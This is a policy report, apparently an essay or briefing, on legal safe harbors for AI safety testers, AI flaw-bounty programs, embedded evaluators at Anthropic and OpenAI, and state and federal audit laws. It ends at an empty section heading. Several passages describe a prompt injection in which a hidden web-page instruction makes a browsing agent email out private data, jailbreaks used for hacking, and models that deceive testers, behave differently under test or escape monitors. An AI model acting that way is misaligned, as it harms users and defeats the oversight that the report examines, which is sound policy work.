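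Security researchers still fear legal action despite recent improvements. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom who had dealt with legal risk, and eight professionals who support these researchers. In an article on the findings, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that some researchers had abandoned projects and others had "stockpiled" flaws, keeping them secret because they were afraid to report them. One said a stranger had offered a large sum for such a stockpile. Researchers also doubted that the improvements would last, because many rest on non-binding guidance.

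The interviewees cited contract law, including terms of service, more often than any anti-hacking law. This is encouraging for the AI safe harbor proposal, because a company can waive its own terms without new legislation. But the interviews covered only people who had already run into legal risk, so they can't show how common that risk is.

In *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, half the respondents had received at least one legal threat, but most of those threatened did not retract or change their work. People who gave up early may be less likely to answer such a survey.

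### Did safe harbors cause the change?

Safe harbors came too late to have started outside security testing. In 2018, 23 years after Netscape's bug bounty, legal researchers were still proposing a safe harbor from the two main US laws that worried security researchers. By then, mailing lists, conferences and bounties had already made outside testing familiar to many companies.

The best evidence on what attracts testers comes from Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*. They asked 56 people who look for flaws to earn bounties to list what affected their choices, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. When choosing between programs, participants cared most about scope, meaning which products and flaws a program covers. The worst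 problems were slow replies and disputes with companies.

Bug hunters rated safe harbors as fairly important, and six said they wouldn't join a program without one. Yet they ranked legal threats as the second least important of the challenges they faced. Safe harbors may work so well that the people they cover stop worrying, or people who worry about lawsuits may avoid bounties and so never have taken part in the study. The results fit both explanations, but they suggest that a company that wants more testers should also pay them, respond to them and cover more of its products.

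Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, judge that the legal risks have become better understood and in some respects eased considerably. Safe harbors probably contributed by bringing in more cautious researchers and giving hesitant companies standard wording to copy. There is no good way to separate their effect from that of bounties, court rulings and decades of argument.

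The precedent may also be too optimistic for AI, where flaws are often harder to fix. A company that learns its chatbot is biased may face bad publicity without an easy fix, which gives it less reason to welcome the next tester.

### What AI companies have changed

OpenAI made the clearest change in response to the safe harbor proposal. In late January 2024, after seeing a draft, it extended its legal protection from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues called this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, although it wasn't clear which activities it covered. This shows that researchers can persuade a company to change its wording, but not that anyone ran a new study as a result. OpenAI's current usage policies also ban "unsolicited safety testing", so testers can't be sure what the company allows.

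The best evidence on the wider industry is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods, released in September 2025 and presented in revised form at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium. They searched for the flaw-reporting rules of 264 AI companies, drawn from product lists published by the research firm Gartner. They found 168 documents and sorted the contents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. For the 48 companies whose rules mentioned AI flaws, they also looked for older versions of the rules.

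Researchers found no way to report a flaw at 36% of the companies they examined. Another 40% ran paid bounties, 16% had an unpaid disclosure program, and most of the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws, though 48% of model developers did.

Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. In total, roughly 54 companies had one, about a fifth of the full sample. Policies that mentioned AI were more detailed in almost every respect, so mentioning AI and offering a safe harbor probably both reflect a more experienced security team. The gap doesn't mean that thinking about AI leads companies to protect researchers.

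A safe harbor clause is also little use to someone whose test is outside the policy's scope. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies that mentioned a type of flaw accepted reports of it:

| Type of flaw | Accepted reports |
|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 of 9 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 of 10 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a system) | 10 of 14 |
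| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 of 11 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 of 7 |

Companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data, but were much less willing to accept reports about a model's outputs. Some gave reasons, including Google, which argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. But discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study, and only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. The incident figures come largely from news coverage, which may exaggerate the share of newsworthy problems.

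Piao and colleagues identified 205 AI-related rule changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. More than half concerned which products and flaws the companies would accept reports about. Seven companies updated their rules in 2023, and at least 20 did in 2024. This increase is not good evidence that the March 2024 proposal had an effect, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had already given companies many new AI products to write rules for.

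The study measured companies' written policies, so it can't show whether companies kept their promises. It may also miss protection that companies offer in practice. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor had fixed AI flaws even though its policy never mentioned them.

### New programs in 2026

OpenAI was one of eight companies that sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel when Piao and colleagues examined its rules. It had argued that model flaws are a poor fit for bounties because they can't be "fixed directly". In March 2026 it partly reversed that position and launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some safety problems that aren't security holes.

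OpenAI's program lists attacks on AI agents first (OpenAI, 2026). For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that make someone's browsing agent send the attacker private emails. A report of such an attack qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. The program also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways to evade account bans.

The program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for particular dangers. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The student's medical study might show harm, but biased advice rarely has a specific fix, so the study could easily fall outside the program. OpenAI also doesn't mention a legal safe harbor or protection against suspension in its announcement.

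Anthropic's newest reporting channel is more open. After reports of a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking, the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch. Anthropic then set up a program for reporting such jailbreaks, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as much more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and can warn other companies that have the same flaw. The program pays nothing and covers only jailbreaks related to hacking.

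Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why Anthropic treats these jailbreaks so differently from those involving biological or chemical weapons, where its bounty still requires secrecy. If they are right, companies can change quickly when they have a strong reason to, but a proposal from researchers may not be enough.

### Could the promises be empty?

AI companies haven't been suing good-faith testers, so they give up very little by promising not to. A company could publish such a promise, be praised for it and change nothing else. The promise is therefore weak evidence that the company has changed, but it can still help researchers. If a student thinks the chance of a lawsuit is 1% and the company knows it is close to zero, the promise can remove most of the student's fear.

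A promise to protect researchers' accounts is a better test of a company's commitment, because the company must then review appeals and sometimes let embarrassing research continue. Few companies seem willing to make this promise. Neither OpenAI's bounty announcement nor the published guidance for HackerOne's AI safe harbor includes it.

Companies also decide how serious a report is, as OpenAI's own teams do with submissions to its bounty. They have reasons to play down a serious jailbreak, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, and a written record of a known danger might help someone sue them later. A safe harbor protects the researcher but doesn't address the company's own legal worries. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts inside the industry, yet it finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings and set the timetable for fixes. Researchers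 without such contacts can expect less. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting buttons, they found no way to describe how a jailbreak works and got no acknowledgement that anyone had received the report.

One proposal would let researchers appeal to an independent expert who would apply published criteria. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would publish how often it did so. Such an appeal process would be a sensible addition to any safe harbor, since bug hunters in ordinary software already rank disputes among their worst problems.

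Confidentiality terms damage the norm more directly. If researchers can never describe what they did, newcomers can't learn which tests a company tolerated, how long it took to respond or whether the tester kept their account, so they have only their own fears to guide them. CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon's coordination center for software flaws, urges companies to avoid non-disclosure agreements where possible, because many people would leave a flaw unreported rather than sign such an agreement. The narrower agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would avoid much of this harm.

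If safe harbors succeed, they could also leave companies with more reports to check. People can now use AI to produce flaw reports in bulk, and many are worthless. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says this has made checking submissions dramatically harder, and that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026. An AI company that invites anyone to report harmful answers could expect even more reports, since producing one takes only a chatbot and some time. Requiring repeated tests and a success rate, as the flaw reports proposed in 2025 do, would discourage some careless submissions, but the company would still need enough staff to read the rest.

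## Are evaluators chosen by the companies independent?

They are partly independent. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators write their own conclusions, and several can tell the public when the company has made them leave something out. But the companies chose them, limit what they see and decide whether to invite them back.

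### The promises of September 2026

During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Evaluators such as METR would check that Anthropic kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

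The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded on 18 September with an open letter. Its dozens of signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter set these conditions, besides asking for several evaluators at each company:

- Evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors.
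- They can speak freely to the board and other governing bodies.
- They are free to publish their results.
- The company can't coerce them or retaliate against them.

METR stood to benefit from generous terms because it was likely to be one of the evaluators. It also knew from experience what such work requires. The letter is a useful standard for comparison because the Forum published it before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their terms with METR, Apollo Research and the others.

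OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that abusers could exploit, but harder to justify when the finding is that a company broke a promise, because there is nothing to patch and the delay mostly spares the company embarrassment.

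### Anthropic's terms with Accenture and METR

Anthropic's first new partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work on red teaming, safeguards and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

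*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Accounting firms that sold consulting services to the companies they audited had a similar conflict of interest.

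The arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported further terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and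 details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These are fairly strong terms. If Anthropic removed a paragraph because it was embarrassing, METR could tell readers that the redaction was unjustified. Readers still wouldn't know what the paragraph contained, but they would have a reason to ask about it.

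METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined Anthropic's account of the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

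For that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the October terms describe. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on redacted material. Terms can differ even between reports involving the same two organisations, so readers need to check them for each report.

### OpenAI's terms with its four evaluators

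OpenAI's earlier terms were stricter. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the work:

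- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can choose what to investigate within that run and the agreed access.
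- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

The published terms for Apollo Research and Transluce are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
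| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about this | Whether it considers a redaction justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

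Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

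Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This partly meets the September letter's condition about access to governing bodies and means executives can't hide a bad finding from everyone above them.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Suppose Transluce finds that a released model deceives its testers in 2 of 100 trials and an unreleased one does so in 30. It could publish only the first figure, which would be accurate but far too reassuring. Transluce could say that the restrictions had affected its conclusions, but without the second figure, readers couldn't tell how much.

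### Talking to employees

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its right to publicly explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement.

One of those limits applies to what Apollo learns in conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes, but it makes an employee's account much less useful when no other record exists.

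OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This might well deter an employee from raising a complaint about a manager.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

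OpenAI has also fired three safety researchers over information they allegedly shared with an outside safety group. The allegation doesn't establish what they shared or whether sharing it was improper. Companies' interest in protecting trade secrets is legitimate, as is their staff's interest in knowing which conversations about safety could get them fired. Giving staff written permission to speak to embedded evaluators, with a promise not to retaliate, would serve both interests better than a list of approved employees.

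Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced the company to admit them, but concluded that the program didn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the program as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The program may satisfy that promise, which is much less specific than Altman's.

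### Tests of independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare their terms more easily than they can from separate announcements. But an evaluator could disclose every restriction on its work and still be unable to publish its most important result.

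*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, describes what should make an auditor independent of the company:

- The auditor discloses its financial relationships.
- Standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor.
- People wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction.
- The auditor chooses its methods and can change the scope when new problems appear.
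- The company can correct factual errors but can't influence the conclusions.

The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so evaluators helped write the tests that now apply to them. The tests are still demanding, and current arrangements don't fully meet them.

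Transluce is the most financially independent, because it takes no fee. METR also has other sources of income. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing one company's cooperation probably wouldn't threaten its survival. Accenture is less financially independent, since Anthropic pays it directly.

Goodfire's position is also awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence. But as Mowshowitz points out, a firm whose main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their training is acting more like a consultant than an auditor.

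**Selection.** None of the arrangements passes this test. The companies chose every evaluator and negotiated different terms with each, so a company can replace a critical evaluator with a gentler one. Publicity offers some protection, because Anthropic, for example, would look bad if it removed METR soon after an unfavorable report, and METR could explain what had happened.

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Gyges argues that METR would still fail the independence rules for accountants. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. He also considers METR too small for the job, and notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

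This criticism is persuasive about METR's authority, since six people invited by Anthropic can't make the company do anything. The argument about social ties is harder to assess. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them know one another. Disclosing these ties helps readers judge the risk, and METR could reduce it by keeping people off assessments of companies where they have close friends. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, though a finding that threatened a product launch would be a much harder test.

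METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. Transluce can bring some of its own tests but has to ask for further access. Both have more freedom than someone who only checks OpenAI's existing results, but neither can freely pursue a problem beyond these limits.

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, or how much confidence an audit can give. Level 1 matches best practice when the paper came out. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which isn't yet possible. OpenAI's pilots probably go beyond Level 1 in access, but their scope is too narrow for Level 2. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to Level 2.

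### What only an insider can see

There are strong arguments for embedded evaluation despite these weaknesses. Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before release, when a badly behaved model could already do harm or tamper with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere it runs a model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

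An embedded evaluator can help address all three problems. It can examine earlier versions of a model, check the monitors and read records of ordinary use, which contain fewer cues that the model is being tested. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an earlier assessment in which METR got information that an outsider with an ordinary account couldn't have obtained. METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

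Even government evaluators can have too little access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly check the final version of its safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix, but the public had to take its word for it. An evaluator still inside the company at that point could have tested the fix.

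An evaluator can have deep access without the company watching. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by Brundage's organisation, AVERI, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Google DeepMind staff thought this would matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Hiding the prompts would also make it harder for a company to prepare a model for the specific questions in a test.

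### Why access is not evidence

Critics mostly accept that outsiders need access, but doubt that access is enough. Brookings asked in September how to ensure that embedded evaluation would produce useful results. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

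An evaluator who has access to a company's records may still have too little evidence to rule out rare problems. Suppose a company lets an evaluator read 300 records of a model's internal use, and none shows the model deceiving anyone. If the records are a random sample, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the rate of deception is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding no cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. But if the company ran the model a million times, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 10,000 deceptions.

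If the company picked the 300 records, the calculation doesn't apply. The evaluator also has to be able to recognise deception, which is difficult if the model hides it well. Readers learn very little from a statement that the evaluator had access to internal records, so a useful report would also explain how the evaluator chose the records, how many it read and how well its method detects deception planted as a test.

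Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, are more worried that leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. This makes independent evaluation depend on the goodwill of a few companies and leaves it open to capture.

An unpaid evaluator can still be captured if it needs the company's permission to work, because it could lose that permission. Transluce isn't taking OpenAI's money, but it hopes to return in early 2027 for a larger assessment with deeper access, and the two sides haven't finalised the details. It would be natural for an evaluator in that position to choose the milder of two defensible wordings. There is no evidence that Transluce has done so, and its openness about the terms counts in its favor.

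Kalkar and colleagues also object that embedded evaluation narrows the purpose of testing to what developers need. The same model might draft emails for one customer and screen job applicants for another, and the second use may need an assessment even if the first does not. They think a finding should apply only to the version, setting and use that the evaluator examined. All four work for the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a broader market for evaluators. Their point about context is still sound, because an evaluator studying OpenAI's training runs won't learn how an employer's hiring software treats older applicants.

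The critics propose institutions that would make evaluators less dependent on the company's favor, including official designation of evaluators and funding that doesn't come directly from the company being tested. Evaluators share some of the critics' doubts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

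### Why open testing is still necessary

A team of six inside a company can't do the work of thousands of outside people. The embedded teams are focusing on deception, loss of control and the safeguards against them. None of the published plans covers medical advice in Kiswahili, copied film scenes or a teddy bear that talks to children about sex.

Outsiders can also check the work of embedded evaluators. If an evaluator concludes that a model's safeguards are strong and a student defeats them in an afternoon, the public learns that the evaluator missed something. The company can't prevent this by choosing another evaluator, but it can close the student's account, so protection for uninvited testers matters even at a company with a good embedded program.

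But open testing can't replace embedded evaluation either, because people with ordinary accounts see only the released product. More testers would find more flaws in it, but they still couldn't tell whether an unreleased model tried to escape its controls last month, or whether a monitor would have caught it.

Embedded evaluators and outside researchers could make each other more useful. The Belfer Center's researchers couldn't tell how many flaws companies had fixed quietly, but an embedded evaluator could find out from internal records. Outsiders could report patterns in the released product, which the evaluator could use to decide where to look in the training data.

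Some supporters of deep access want both kinds of testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided it follows established best practices. Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight and supports wider access for other researchers.

Companies may be less keen on having both invited and uninvited testers. Inviting four respected organisations makes it easier for a company to argue that outsiders don't need to test its product, and lets it keep control over who does. OpenAI's current usage policies, which ban "unsolicited safety testing", took effect four days after it announced its embedded evaluators.

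## What does the law require or protect?

Lawmakers have done far more to create official evaluators than to protect people who test AI without an invitation. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors, and other US laws and bills would have governments designate, register or license people to assess AI. Someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account has gained almost no legal protection since 2024. The closest thing to a legal safe harbor is a promise in the European Union's voluntary code of practice, and that promise covers evaluators the developer has selected.

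### Official evaluators in US law

| Measure | Who must undergo evaluation | Who evaluates | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | An auditor the developer hires each year | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Organizations the state designates | The criteria for designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Auditors on a state register | The register, but not the audit reports |
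| Connecticut's pilot | Nobody | Up to five organizations the state approves | Participants must take part openly; annual reports go to the attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers above set levels of revenue and spending | An auditor the developer hires and, for the largest, a licensed verifier too | A summary and redacted audit report; verifiers report to the government and the developer |

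### Illinois's annual audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also regulate these companies, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither state's frontier law requires an audit.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and an auditor checks whether it has done so. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough. For example, a framework might commit a developer to one test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons. If the developer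 runs the test, the auditor can report that it complied, even if the test is far too easy.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still replace an auditor after a critical report. It is also unclear whether selling consulting services to the developer counts as a forbidden financial interest. Both problems contributed to the failures in accounting.

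Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can make them read these materials on its premises and restrict their notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

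The company sends the same redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so officials may know little more than the public. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR say that a redaction was unjustified, but the audit provisions give auditors no express right to do so. Cooley warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which gives developers another reason to redact as much as they can.

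The law also covers a narrow set of risks. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. A chatbot that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people might do more harm in total, but that wouldn't meet this definition.

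### The federal FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would add a check on the frameworks themselves. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require annual audits much like those in Illinois, though the auditor could also question staff and examine the company's systems. It would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A young company with $200 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in development spending would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

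Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would assess whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw the findings. The report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access.

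The bill would also give verifiers a reason to be strict. If a verified model turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the government would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier that approved weak safeguards to please its client would therefore risk its business. This improves on the Illinois audits, although the developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

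Deciding whether safeguards are adequate would be difficult. Under the bill, they are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A verifier who multiplied probability by size would count a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths as one expected death. A model that seemed likely to save two lives would then pass, although many people would want stronger precautions against a disaster on that scale. Testing can help estimate the probability of a disaster, but society would still have to decide how cautious to be.

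The federal bill might also override the Illinois audit requirement. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, says the bill would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. The Illinois law already allows a developer to comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

### California and Connecticut

California's governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026 that prepare for audits but don't require any developer to undergo one. The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The agency must consider their expertise, finances and freedom from control by the companies they assess. Designated organizations will report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and relevant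 changes in their funding, but they don't have to report their findings about any AI system.

Developers may still want an assessment because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law will be relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit whether companies' internal controls comply with state law. From January 2029, these auditors must register, and the state will publish their details and a description of their procedures. The audit report goes to the audited company, and nobody is required to publish it. Auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for that company in the previous 12 months.

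CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows that legislators weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to judge it leniently.

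AB 1405 probably doesn't affect uninvited testers. Someone who asks a hiring chatbot 200 questions to see whether it discriminates is studying its answers, not the company's internal controls. But the law bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers and has no express exemption for academics or journalists. A clear exemption would have spared cautious researchers from having to work out whether the law applies to them.

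The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a verification pilot that will run from October 2027 to March 2031. The pilot can cover more ordinary harms than the Illinois law, including personal injury, property damage and loss of privacy. Each organization that applies must propose a definition of acceptable risk and explain how it will measure whether an AI model meets it.

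A verifier that wants customers has a reason to propose a lenient definition, but the state can reject its application. The state can also withdraw approval later if the verifier's methods were materially deficient and a model it verified causes the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent. Developers take part voluntarily, and can use a favorable assessment as evidence if someone sues them over an injury or property damage. They lose this benefit if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction, and they can't use the assessment against the attorney general.

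More requirements are likely. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia is studying whether to use verification organizations, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them. Vietnam already requires independent testing of high-risk AI systems before release, according to Cooley.

### What these laws offer uninvited testers

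The Illinois law gives the public one small role. The state must create a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident, such as a death after a company loses control of a model. Officials must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. Most flaws that outsiders find wouldn't qualify as critical safety incidents, including a student's finding that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some ethnic groups.

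The measures on verification don't stop a company from suing that student or closing the student's account. Kalkar and colleagues describe a federal discussion draft from June 2026 that would have made licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. These verifiers would generally have had a contract with the developer already. The draft would not have given immunity to uninvited testers, who need protection more.

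### The request for a copyright exemption

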